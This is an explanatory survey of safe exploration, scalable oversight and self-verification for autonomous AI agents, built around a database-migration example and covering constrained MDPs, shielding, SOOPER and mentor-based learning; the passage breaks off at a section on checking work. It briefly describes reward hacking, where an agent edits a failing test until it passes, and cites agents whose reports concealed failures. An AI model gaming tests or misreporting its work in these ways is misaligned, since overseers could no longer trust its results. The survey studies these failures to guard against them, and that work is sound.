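# Safe exploration, oversight and self-verification in autonomous AI agents

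## The problem: an agent that acts, learns and judges its own work

An autonomous AI agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment over many steps to complete a task. The environment can be a video game, an office that a robot cleans, or a company's computers. Many agents now in use consist of a language model with access to tools: the model writes a command, a computer executes it, and the output becomes part of the text from which the model writes its next command. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative models because agents act and directly affect the systems they connect to. An agent's wrong command can change a file or a bank balance directly, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer usually has to pass through a person first.

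Research on the safety of such agents has to explain how an agent can learn what its actions do without causing damage, how people can supervise more work than they have time to inspect, and when people should believe an agent's report that it has finished. Researchers have mostly studied these questions separately, but a single ordinary task can raise all three.

### A database migration

Suppose a retailer tells a coding agent to move two million customer records from an old database to a new one, shut the old one down, and report when the work is complete. The agent can read files, write programs and run commands on both databases. Its policy, usually a trained network, is the rule it uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed so far.

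Developers shape such a policy partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many practice tasks, and each attempt is an episode. A program or a person scores what happened with a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions which led to high reward become more probable. In symbols, training searches for the policy π with the largest expected total reward,

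J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T],

where r_t is the reward at step t, T is the number of steps, and the average runs over the episodes that π produces. For a coding agent nearly every r_t may be zero, with a 1 at the end if the tests pass. Nothing in the formula refers to customers. An agent that edits a failing test until it passes also collects its 1, which is a case of reward hacking: scoring well on the measure of success without doing what the designers wanted it to capture.

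The agent then finds an undocumented in-house copying tool and cannot tell from its name whether it leaves the original rows in place. Running the tool on the live database would show what it does. Taking an action partly to learn its effects is called exploration. If the tool deletes each row after copying it, and the nightly backups stopped a month ago without anyone noticing, running it could be irreversible, meaning that neither the agent nor its operator could undo the effects. Safe exploration means learning about an environment without taking actions that cause serious or irreversible harm. Here that could mean reading the tool's source code or trying it on ten invented customers in a scratch database.

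The agent's training may have prepared it badly for this job. Perhaps the databases it practiced on were small and idle and always had backups, while the retailer's takes orders all day. This kind of difference between training and use is called distributional shift.

Oversight and self-verification could each catch a mistake. In oversight, a person or another system inspects the agent's actions or results and can correct or stop it. The simplest form is an engineer who approves every command. In self-verification, the agent checks whether its own output is correct. Suppose the agent counts the rows in both databases, finds two million in each and reports success, but the new database stores telephone numbers as integers and has dropped every leading zero. A row count cannot detect this, so the result is a missed error, a case in which a check reports no problem although the work is wrong.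 A test that the agent writes and runs itself is still self-verification, because the agent chose what to test. External verification is a check whose result does not depend on the agent's own judgement, such as a field-by-field comparison program that an engineer wrote before the agent began.

### Three problems from the 2016 agenda

Much of this vocabulary comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which set out to describe accidents in machine learning in terms that people could experiment on. The paper defines an accident as a case where a designer had an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. It groups five problems by where the process went wrong. Negative side effects and reward hacking arise when the designer writes down the wrong objective. Scalable oversight is the problem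 when the designer has the right objective but can't evaluate it often. Safe exploration and distributional shift are problems where the objective is right but the learning process is at fault.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates scalable oversight with an office-cleaning robot. Roughly, its owners want a result they would be happy with if they spent a few hours inspecting it in detail. Nobody can spend those hours on every training episode, so training relies on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. The robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but put aside a stray phone, and checking for visible dirt does not distinguish between them. For the retailer, the true objective is that deliveries, refunds and legal notices all go to the right people for years afterwards, and the quick signal is that the tests pass.

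Amodei and colleagues proposed studying this as semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes or timesteps, but its performance counts over all of them. In one version, the rewarded episodes are a random sample. In another, which they found more interesting, the agent requests a reward when the information would help most. The obvious baseline ignores the unrewarded episodes and learns slowly from the rest. The challenge is to learn from the unrewarded episodes too, for instance by training a second model to predict the missing rewards, or by learning which easily obtained signals predict the real reward and when. As a first experiment, they suggested simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with reward on a random 10 per cent of episodes. Next would come Atari games in which the agent gets a few true rewards and otherwise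 relies on the score on the screen.

They also hoped that the arrangement would favour openness. An agent that hides a mess under the rug breaks the link between the user's reaction and the real reward, and so loses a source of easily obtained feedback that it needs. The argument assumes that the rare, careful evaluation is reliable. If the careful inspection also misses the mess, the agent is rewarded for hiding it. In the database case, an auditor who samples a hundred records and checks only names and addresses would reward the migration that lost the leading zeros. The 2016 paper proposed this framework as a research direction, along with two others: supervision through noisy hints or aggregate statistics about an agent's decisions, and hierarchies in which a top-level agent delegates to sub-agents and rewards them itself.

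Safe exploration already had a large literature by 2016. A common exploration rule, epsilon-greedy, picks an action at random some fraction of the time; another, R-max, treats every untried action as promising. Neither has any mechanism for avoiding a catastrophe. In an Atari game, the agent just loses some points as a result. Engineers of real systems could often rely on hard-coded protection, such as a routine that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. That works when the designers can list in advance everything that might go wrong, but Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could do so for an agent running a power grid. They described six more general approaches to safe exploration.

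One approach is to change what the agent maximises. Under a risk-sensitive criterion, it optimises the worst case, keeps the probability of a very bad outcome small, or penalises variance in its results. Any of these could make the unknown copying tool unattractive, even if it would probably save an hour. A second approach is to have the agent learn from records of expert behaviour, so that it needs less exploration and can keep any remaining exploration close to the expert's policy. A third is to let the agent make its mistakes in simulation, on a copy of the database, although the paper warned that no simulator captures every complex situation and that some real-world exploration will probably always remain.

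The next two routes restrict where the agent may go. In bounded exploration, the designers identify a set of states in which even the worst action does limited or recoverable harm, and the agent may try anything within that set. For example, a quadcopter can experiment freely while it is high enough for someone to rescue it. One formal version requires that the agent can always return to its earlier state. A scratch database with no connection to the live one would meet that condition. Trusted policy oversight needs a model of the environment and a second policy that the designers already trust. The agent may take any action from which the trusted policy could recover, so a quadcopter may dive towards the ground as long as the trusted policy can pull it up in time. For the retailer, the trusted policy might be a restore procedure that engineers have rehearsed, and deletion would be acceptable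 only while the backup is good. In the sixth route, the agent asks a human before any potentially unsafe action.

Every approach to safe exploration depends on some prior knowledge of danger, such as which outcomes to penalize or where the safe region ends. If a simulator leaves out backup failures, an agent trained in it learns that deletion does little harm.

Distributional shift worried Amodei and colleagues mainly because it can cause poor performance that nobody notices. Speech recognisers trained on clean recordings did badly on noisy ones and were often highly confident in their wrong transcriptions. A medical classifier that is highly confident in a wrong diagnosis never refers the case to a doctor. OpenAI's short companion note, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), described the modest goal of making systems at least "fail gracefully". Amodei and colleagues' paper stated a fuller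 aim, that a model trained on one distribution of situations, p₀, and used in another, p\*, should often perform well on p\* and detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act conservatively or ask for help.

A standard correction shows why this is hard. Suppose that only the frequency of situations x changes between training (p₀) and use (p\*), while the right answer y for each situation stays the same, so that p₀(y|x) = p\*(y|x). One can then estimate how well the model will do in use by weighting each training example by p\*(x)/p₀(x). If 1 per cent of practice databases lacked a backup and half of real ones do, each practice example without a backup counts fifty times, and the estimate rests on very few cases. If every practice database had a backup, there are no examples of the missing case to weight. The assumption that the right answers stay the same also can't be tested when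 the new situations come without right answers attached. The paper called this particularly problematic for safety because it can lead to silent failures.

### How the problems join

Human approval is not a sufficient safeguard for the retailer. According to the 2016 paper, checking risky actions with a person "runs into the scalable oversight problem" because the agent may take too many exploratory actions, or take them too fast, for anyone to judge. If the migration needs 400 commands and an engineer spends one minute on each, she spends six hours and forty minutes approving them. Twenty such agents would need 133 hours of her time. Careful review tends to give way to approval fatigue, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes. Users confirm one prompt after another and stop paying close attention to what they confirm.

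So the agent has to select what the engineer sees. Amodei and colleagues called it a key challenge for the agent to judge well which exploratory actions are risky and which it can safely take alone. Suppose the agent mistakes a destructive command for a harmless one with probability m, and the engineer approves a destructive command that reaches her with probability h. A destructive command then gets through with probability m + (1 − m)h. If, for illustration, m is 10 per cent and h is 1 per cent, the total is 10.9 per cent. Replacing the engineer with a perfect reviewer would lower it only to 10 per cent, because the reviewer never sees the commands the agent misjudges as harmless.

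A final check could catch the damage while someone can still repair it. If the agent's check misses damage one time in ten, and those misses are independent of its earlier misjudgement, damage goes unnoticed in about 1.1 per cent of cases. But the two mistakes can easily have the same cause. Suppose the agent wrongly believes that the copying tool leaves the original rows alone. It tests the tool on a thousand live customers, copying them into a scratch table that it then deletes. Later it migrates the rest, compares the new database with the old one, finds 1,999,000 rows in each and reports success. Its false belief about the tool led it both to run the command and to trust the comparison. When errors coincide like this, the final check adds almost nothing, and the share of cases with unnoticed damage stays near 10 per cent. A customer count from last month's accounts would have exposed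 the loss, because it does not depend on what the agent believes about the tool.

Distributional shift makes this worse, because false beliefs of this kind are most likely in unfamiliar conditions. Amodei and colleagues similarly pointed out that an automated safety check that relies on a trained system can fail silently when real data differ enough from its training data. Agents also create some of the unfamiliar conditions themselves. For example, a coding agent halfway through a migration is working on a database that it has put into a state that never existed before. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of failures in language-model agents, notes that an agent's actions change its environment and create feedback loops. It also lists other sources of shift that a static classifier mostly does not face, such as external tools whose interfaces change and stored memories that go out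 of date.

A fixed rule can partly solve this problem, because some risky actions can be recognised without judgement. For example, a rule can stop every command that contains "delete" and send it to the engineer, whatever the agent believes. But that rule would miss the in-house tool, whose name doesn't show what it does. A rule broad enough to catch every unknown tool would send her hundreds of harmless requests and bring back the fatigue.

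The 2016 paper describes the first half of the problem, which is that people cannot check every action, so the agent must assess its own. It also calls for systems that can detect when they are performing badly. It does not treat an agent's judgment of its own finished work as a separate problem, which was less pressing with the systems of the time. Reports of success matter more when an agent works for hours and a person reads only the summary. Mitchell and colleagues cite work in which agents' reports concealed failures.

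### How the agenda changed

Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, revised the list. It groups open problems under robustness, monitoring, alignment and the safety of the wider systems around a model. Safe exploration and scalable oversight are no longer headings, but the paper covers much of the same material. Under monitoring, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that people need to know when to trust a model and when to override it, and they call for calibrated models. When a calibrated model gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rains 70 per cent of the time. They consider calibration harder on data unlike the training data, which is the kind the retailer's agent works with. They also call for detectors of unusual events that raise few false alarms, since operators who hear too many stop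 responding. Finally, they want agents to prefer easily reversible actions, because an irreversible action removes options from people and may destroy value that nobody had thought to protect.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) raised a different objection, based on real accidents. It compared three of the 2016 problems with cases from deployment, using two fatal crashes for safe exploration. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck near Williston, Florida, after failing to distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Both companies collected data on public roads to improve their software. In Tempe, the operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behaviour afterwards, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that they "rarely did so"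 and named an inadequate safety culture as the cause. The Tesla driver could have overridden the car at any moment. The NTSB cited his over-reliance on the automation and a design that did not keep him engaged.

These cases don't fit the technical sense of exploration well, because on Raji and Dobbe's account the companies were experimenting, and neither car chose an action in order to learn from it. The cases are stronger evidence about oversight, since in both of them a human check was formally in place and a person had the power to intervene, but this made no difference to the outcome.

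Raji and Dobbe's example for scalable oversight was a cancer-treatment adviser from IBM's Watson project, on which the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the system from learning from patient records, so it used guidelines and journal articles as a proxy for clinical experience. When regulators approved a new drug on results from 55 patients, four of them with lung cancer, doctors revised the lung-cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. That looks as much like distributional shift as like scarce feedback, which supports Raji and Dobbe's wider complaint that real failures do not fit neatly into the taxonomy's categories. Their cases led them to call for studying errors in engineering practice as well as in formal design, testing safety problems against real incidents, and considering the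 interests of everyone a system affects as well as the intentions of its designers.

The 2016 headings are still in use. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests for language models, includes safe exploration, scalable oversight and distributional shift. For scalable oversight, it uses GPQA, a collection of very hard questions, to measure how reliably a model reasons under weak supervision. This differs considerably from the original problem, which was that the overseer had limited time. Casper and Mindermann report that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, so people may struggle to verify the oversight itself.

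### Kinds of evidence

A mathematical proof holds wherever its assumptions do. For example, a proof may concern a constrained decision problem, in which an agent maximises reward while keeping expected harm below a limit, but it doesn't show whether a retailer's database satisfies its assumptions. In simulated worlds, researchers can cause and count thousands of disasters, but only the kinds that someone thought to build in. Experimenters working with language models and human overseers can measure how often a check misses an error on tasks whose right answers are already known, though these tasks tend to be shorter and tidier than real work. Records and incident reports from deployed agents show what has gone wrong under real conditions, but seldom how often, because they usually omit how many similar runs went well. Engineering analysis identifies harms that a design rules out, for example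 by giving the agent an account without permission to delete, and its conclusions hold as long as the system in use matches the one analysed.

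## Proofs about exploring without irreversible harm

Proofs about exploration require a mathematical model of the agent's world, usually a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a rule P(s′|s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward r(s, a). "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For the retailer's migration, the state would have to include the contents of both databases, the condition of the backups and everything else that affects what a command does. If the modeller leaves any of this out, no theorem proved from the model is guaranteed to hold for the real migration.

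Eitan Altman set out the constrained version in 1999, and Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe it as the prevalent formalism for safe reinforcement learning. It adds a cost c(s, a) for harm and a limit d. The agent's task is to maximise the expected total reward J(π) subject to

C(π) = E[c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d.

When harm is measured separately from reward, the designer only has to set a limit on expected harm, without deciding how many on-time migrations are worth one lost database. If there are few states and she knows the transition probabilities P, a linear program finds the exact best policy within that limit.

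That policy may have to randomise. Suppose a risky route gives a reward of 10 at an expected cost of 0.02, a safe route gives 4 at no cost, and the limit d is 0.01. The best permitted policy chooses each route with probability 0.5, for an average reward of 7 and an expected cost of 0.01. An optimal agent therefore causes as much expected harm as the limit allows whenever that increases its reward.

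### Putting a price on harm

When the problem is too large for a linear program, the common approach is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a price. It combines the two totals into one expression,

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d),

where λ ≥ 0 is the price of a unit of cost. With λ fixed, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc, and any standard algorithm can work on it. The method then measures the cost of the resulting policy and adjusts the price:

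λ ← max(0, λ + α(C(π) − d)),

where α sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises while the policy is over the limit and falls when there is room to spare. The two steps alternate until, under suitable conditions, the policy and the price settle at the solution of the original problem.

After the penalty, the risky route is worth 10 − 0.02λ, so the agent prefers it until λ reaches 300. If λ starts at zero and α = 1,000, each round on the risky route adds 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 to λ, so the agent spends thirty rounds at twice the permitted cost before it changes its behaviour. After that it switches back and forth between the routes, and its average cost meets the limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) stress this weakness in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. Adjusting λ this way guarantees that the policy satisfies the limit when training converges, but not that the policies the agent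 runs before then do.

Their own algorithm tries to keep every intermediate policy close to the limit. The difficulty is that the agent has data only from its old policy, while a new policy will visit different states. Achiam and colleagues estimate the new policy's cost from the old data, using the cost advantage of each action, meaning how much more cost it leads to than the old policy's usual behaviour in that state. The algorithm chooses the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is at most d and whose action probabilities stay near the old ones. "Near" means that the average KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is at most a step size η. Under those conditions they prove that

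C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2η) · γ · A / (1 − γ)².

Here C is a discounted total, in which a cost t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ for some γ below 1. A is the new policy's largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, in any state.

The bound can be too loose to limit the risk of a catastrophe. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01, the extra term is about 1,400 times A, so even A = 0.01 allows an overshoot of 14. If the only cost is 1 for a catastrophe that can happen once, the total can never exceed 1, so the bound rules out nothing. Reducing the overshoot to 0.01 with the same A would require a step size of about 5 × 10⁻⁹, some two million times smaller. Achiam and colleagues give a version of the update that provably stays within the limit, but they expected its steps to be too small in practice and used the looser one. Their program also replaces the exact update with linear approximations and sampled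 estimates, and it has a recovery step for policies that exceed the limit. As a safety margin, it adds the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the agent's cost.

Sampling can also miss rare disasters. The agent estimates C(π) by running π and counting the harm. If a policy causes a catastrophe in 1 per cent of episodes, a batch of 100 episodes has a 37 per cent chance of containing none, and the agent then estimates C(π) as zero.

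### What a limit on the average permits

Suppose again that a catastrophe has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, that nothing else has a cost, and that d = 0.01 per episode, without discounting. C(π) is then the probability of catastrophe. An agent with C(π) = d in each of 10,000 training episodes will cause about 100 catastrophes, and the chance that it causes none is around 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The designer would have to set d to one in a million to bring the expected number of catastrophes during training down to 0.01.

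Discounting weakens the limit further. With γ = 0.99, a catastrophe at step 500 counts as 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. A policy that is certain to destroy the database at step 500 therefore satisfies a limit of 0.01.

None of this matters much for gearbox wear or budget overruns, where people care about averages. For irreversible harm, the natural requirement is that c(s, a) stays below its limit at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm whose motors may be permanently damaged the first time the torque exceeds the maximum. They note that such constraints are hard to learn under and that engineers often enforce them by filtering the agent's actions from outside.

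In a world with any randomness, it is usually impossible to guarantee that no violation will ever happen, so theorists instead prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no violation happens at any step of the run. With δ = 0.01, a training run has at most a 1% chance of containing a catastrophe, however many episodes it has. The expectation limit with the same value, 0.01, allowed a hundred catastrophes in one run.

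### Staying where return is possible

Most exploration algorithms with guarantees assume that the world is ergodic, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. This assumption fails for a helicopter, which can't recover from a crash. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety as the ability to return. Suppose the operator recalls the agent at a random moment. An exploration policy is safe at level q if some return policy would then bring the agent home with probability at least q, averaged over the agent's beliefs about how the world works.

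They rejected simpler definitions before requiring a single return policy that works well across all the worlds the agent considers possible. Labelling individual states and actions as safe fails because safety depends on the whole plan. An action with a 2 per cent chance of breaking the robot may be acceptable once, but repeating it a hundred times would probably break the robot. Requiring only that a way back exists fails too. If the agent thinks the left and right paths are equally likely to be the way out of a valley, and the wrong one is a dead end, then a way out exists but every plan for finding it fails half the time.

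Planning in the average of those worlds also fails. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, and a certain action always leads home in one but never in the other. In the average world each attempt succeeds half the time, so an agent that keeps trying is sure to get home, even though its real chance is 50 per cent.

Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so an efficient exact method is unlikely. Their algorithm instead uses a stricter condition that is practical to check. It plans in the average world but subtracts a penalty for every transition the agent is unsure about. In the example above, the penalty lowers the estimated chance of return from 100 per cent to zero, while the true chance is 50 per cent. Because of the penalty, the agent never overestimates its safety, but it also rejects some safe exploration.

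The designer must supply a home state and a prior belief about the dynamics. Under that belief, what the agent observes in one state must tell it something about others, so that it can learn about an action before trying it. The designer must also decide what the state includes. If the model leaves out a fence, a helicopter that hits the fence and lands safely still counts as having returned. In software, restoring a snapshot counts as a return only for what the snapshot covers.

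*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) deals with a different gap in the agent's knowledge. In its main example, a Mars rover knows where each move will take it but not which slopes it can manage. It starts on ground that the operators know to be safe and takes measurements as it goes. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts unknown values from measurements nearby, estimates the safety value of each unvisited place, with a margin of error. A place joins the safe set when the bottom of its margin is above the safety threshold and the rover can get there and back through places already in the set. The set grows until it includes everything the rover can safely reach from where it started, to within the accuracy that the user chose.

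When the researchers dropped the requirement that the simulated rover be able to return safely, it soon reached a spot with no safe path to its next target. The proof depends on a safe starting area and a correct assumption about how smoothly the terrain varies. A narrow crevasse between two measured points would violate that assumption. By design, the rover never explores safe ground that lies beyond an unsafe strip.

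If the designer can write the danger down as a rule, the agent may not need to measure anything. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) uses rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, such as "never shut down the old database before the comparison has passed". An algorithm combines the rule with a simplified model of the environment to produce a shield, a program that checks each action the agent proposes and replaces those that would lead to a violation. A useful shield has to look ahead, because a car travelling at full speed one metre from a wall can no longer avoid hitting it.

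The shield depends only on the rule, the simplified model and what passes between the agent and its environment, so the guarantee holds for a network of any size, trained in any way. This makes shields attractive for agents whose inner workings nobody understands. The main downside, according to the paper, is that somebody must already have an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. Like a rule against commands that contain "delete", a shield for the retailer would allow the undocumented copying tool unless the shield's author had listed that tool as a possible means of deletion.

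### What the 2026 methods relax

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) write in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that methods with proofs struggle to scale, while more scalable methods typically fail to ensure safety during learning. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts from a conservative policy that performs poorly but safely, which might be trained in a simulator or on previously recorded data. This policy serves much the same purpose as the trusted policy in the 2016 agenda.

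At each step, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes its proposed action and the conservative policy then takes over for good. If the sum is below the limit d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the conservative policy acts. With a limit of 5 and a cost so far of 3, an action with an estimate of 1.5 is allowed and one with an estimate of 2.5 is not. The estimate comes from a learned model of the world, with a penalty added wherever the model is uncertain, so the agent can explore more freely as its data improve. The agent does its bolder exploration inside the model. A simulated episode ends as soon as the conservative policy would have to step in, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have earned, so it benefits only from plans that beat the conservative policy without triggering it.

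Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy in every training episode keeps its expected cost within d. The 1 − δ is the probability that the learned model's margins of error contain the truth. Even when they do, the limit applies only to the average cost. If each catastrophe has a cost of 1, a limit of d = 0.01 is compatible with 100 catastrophes in 10,000 episodes.

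SOOPER's proof bounds the agent's total regret over all episodes, where regret is the reward an agent misses compared with the best safe policy. ActSafe, an earlier method, was proved to reach a good final policy but could perform badly throughout training. Another method, MASE, assumes an emergency stop that works in any state, which SOOPER doesn't need. However, SOOPER's designer must supply the conservative policy, which has to be safe in every world that the initial model allows, and known limits on how abruptly and how intricately the dynamics can vary. Each episode must also still begin with a reset.

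SOOPER uses pessimism as a substitute for finding the worst of all the plausible worlds, which nobody can do exactly. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead draws a finite number M of worlds at random from the model and requires the policy to satisfy a slightly tightened limit in all of them. If M is large enough, then with probability 1 − δ at least one sampled world is close to the real one, and a policy that is safe in all the samples is also safe in reality. Safety here again refers to expected cost per episode.

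The sufficient M grows fast with the number of state variables m, because the chance that a random sample lands near the truth shrinks exponentially. That chance is at least e^(−mκ), where κ depends on the complexity of the dynamics and on how close the sample must be. With κ = 5 and δ = 0.05, for example, one state variable needs 444 samples and four need about 1.5 billion. Vignola and colleagues call their number a conservative worst case and report that far fewer samples worked in their experiments, but the theorem's guarantee does not cover a robot that uses so few. The method removes the intractable worst-case search but still requires prior knowledge. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that safety is "generally ill-posed" without any, and they assume that at least one policy is safe, with a margin to spare, in every initially admissible world.

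Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, set a stricter aim, which is that training should never visit an unsafe state. The agent learns only from a behaviour policy that stays within a safe set. That policy can be mediocre, which relaxes the usual demand for expert demonstrations, but it must act with some randomness so that the agent sees alternatives. From this experience the agent learns Q(s, a), an estimate of the total reward that follows each action. With a finite list of actions, the final policy gives each one a probability proportional to

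π_b(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/τ),

where π_b is the behaviour policy and τ sets how strongly the agent favours high estimates. An action that π_b never takes has probability zero, however good it looks. With continuous actions such as steering angles, the method describes behaviour with Gaussian noise, which gives every range of angles some probability, and the zeros disappear. Lim and colleagues concede that the safe-set assumption is "primarily conceptual" and may be hard to meet in some environments. For a policy copied from a safe dataset, they don't claim safety in live use and train offline instead. The hard part of safe exploration has moved into the assumption.

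Heavy computation also limited the rover's method. The time a Gaussian process needs grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times the data takes roughly a thousand times as long. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. The program stores running totals for each of the map's finitely many cells and, after each measurement, updates only those within a fixed radius, so the work per measurement doesn't keep growing as data accumulates.

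Their safety argument can be worked through by hand. Suppose the safety value must be at least 2, the rover is confident that its present spot has a value of at least 5, and the value can change by at most 1 per metre. Everything within 3 metres is then safe, and the rover may go there if it can also get back. The theorem guarantees safety at every step of the run with probability 1 − δ, which is a stronger kind of guarantee than SOOPER's. It replaces an earlier method's assumption about the complexity of the safety function with a limit on how fast the function can change. But the user must know that limit, the initial safe cells and where every action leads. If the value can actually fall by 4 per metre, a spot 1 metre away could have a value of only 1, and the calculation would still classify it as safe.

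### The trap

A short argument shows why all of these methods need prior knowledge of the danger. Suppose an agent has a familiar action that gives a reward of ½ per step and two untried actions, A and B, that look alike. One of them gives a reward of 1 per step from then on, and the other destroys the agent. A is fatal in one possible world, and B is fatal in a second.

Let q be the probability that the agent ever tries A or B. Until it does, it sees the same things in both worlds, so the probability that it tries A first is the same in both, and likewise for B. These two probabilities add up to q, so one of them is at least q/2, and in the world where that action is fatal the agent dies with at least that probability. To keep the risk at or below 1 per cent in both worlds, q can be at most 2 per cent. In at least 98 per cent of runs, the agent therefore stays with the familiar action for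 ever and gives up half of the attainable reward at every step. A better algorithm can't avoid this, because the agent has no information about which action is fatal until it tries one.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls a two-action form of this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and describes three ways around it. Most learning theory assumes that the agent can recover from any error, through periodic resets or an ergodic world. Some of it makes this assumption less obviously, by comparing the agent only with what the best policy would achieve from the agent's current state. All actions are equally bad in Hell, so an agent stuck there counts as performing perfectly. A smaller body of work gives the agent prior knowledge, as the methods above do. The third approach is to let the agent ask for help.

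### Asking a mentor

An agent that can ask a question can tell the two worlds apart without anyone dying, because the answer differs between them. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out when an agent can avoid catastrophe while asking few questions. At each of T steps, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows the action she would take. Each action has a payoff, the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the probability of surviving all T steps. Regret is the mentor's survival probability minus the agent's.

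The product is a much stricter standard than the averages common in learning theory. If the risk at each step is 1/√T, the average risk goes to zero as T grows, which would usually count as success. But at T = 10,000 the risk is 1 per cent per step, and catastrophe is all but certain. Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to go to zero. They also require the number of questions to grow more slowly than T, so that the agent becomes self-sufficient.

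In general this is impossible, even under an assumption called local generalisation: in situation x, doing what the mentor would do in a similar situation x′ is less safe than doing what she would do in x by at most L times the distance between x and x′. The proof divides the range of inputs into many small sections, each with its own right action, so the agent can't use an answer from one section to work out the right action in the next. With a million steps, 1,000 questions, 30,000 sections and L = 1, the agent has to guess in nearly all of the sections and guesses wrong about half the time. Each wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 120,000, but the agent takes about 483,000 of them, so its probability of surviving is about 2 per cent, whereas a mentor who knows the right action in every section is certain to survive.

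The positive theorem excludes mentors of that kind. It assumes that the agent knows a class of policies containing the mentor's, and that this class has a finite complexity v by one of two standard measures, the Littlestone dimension or the VC dimension. In the VC case the inputs must also be "smooth", meaning that no adversary can concentrate them on a few awkward points; a number σ expresses how smooth. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers it when the policy disagrees with the mentor's answers. It asks questions at random moments, and also whenever the action it is about to take is one that the mentor has never shown it in a similar enough situation. The random questions help to keep mistakes few, and the others limit how bad any single mistake can be. With two actions and inputs described by n numbers, the expected regret is of order

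(vL/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T,

and the expected number of questions is of order

T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · ((v/σ) log T + Dⁿ),

where D is the largest distance between inputs. In the Littlestone case σ drops out, and a standard reduction extends the result to more than two actions.

These rates are slow. Ignoring constants and logarithms, over a million steps with n = 1, the regret is 0.01 and the agent asks 100,000 questions. With n = 10, the regret is about 0.52 and the agent asks about 720,000 questions. At one minute per answer, even 100,000 questions would take the retailer's engineer about 1,670 hours. The theorem shows that an agent can in principle become both safe and self-sufficient, but not that it would do so in a practical amount of time.

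The 2024 paper dealt only with avoiding catastrophe and left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in a Markov decision process with irreversible actions and no resets. A year later Plaut and colleagues proved that it can, with regret and the number of questions both growing more slowly than T. Regret compares the reward that the agent and the mentor would each collect by following their own paths from the same starting state, so if the agent falls into the trap, its regret includes all the reward it never reaches. Earlier proofs of this type needed a finite number of states, which lets the agent eventually ask about every state, but the new proof covers infinitely many. Regret grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so for n = 10 the agent would again lose about half of the reward per step over a million steps, ignoring constants.

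The agent in these theorems is also only as safe as its mentor, who has to be available at every step. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that where no almost-always-safe mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application. Local generalisation is probably the more fragile assumption for software. It is reasonable for a vehicle, because a road one metre to the left usually needs much the same steering. But adding a single space to a shell command that clears a temporary folder can make it erase the disk. The algorithm needs a measure of distance that places those two commands far apart, and whoever supplies it must already know a good deal about what the commands do.

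## Proofs and models about checking work versus producing it

The mentor in Plaut and colleagues' theorems has to know the right action herself. In many plans for supervising agents, the overseer only has to recognise correct work, and in self-verification the agent has to do the same with its own output. These plans depend on checking work being easier than producing it, which is true for only some tasks.

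### Where a check costs less than the work

Sudoku is the usual example of a problem whose solution is easier to check than to find. A person can check a completed 9 × 9 grid by confirming that it keeps the printed clues and that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9 once, but she may have to try many combinations to fill the grid in.

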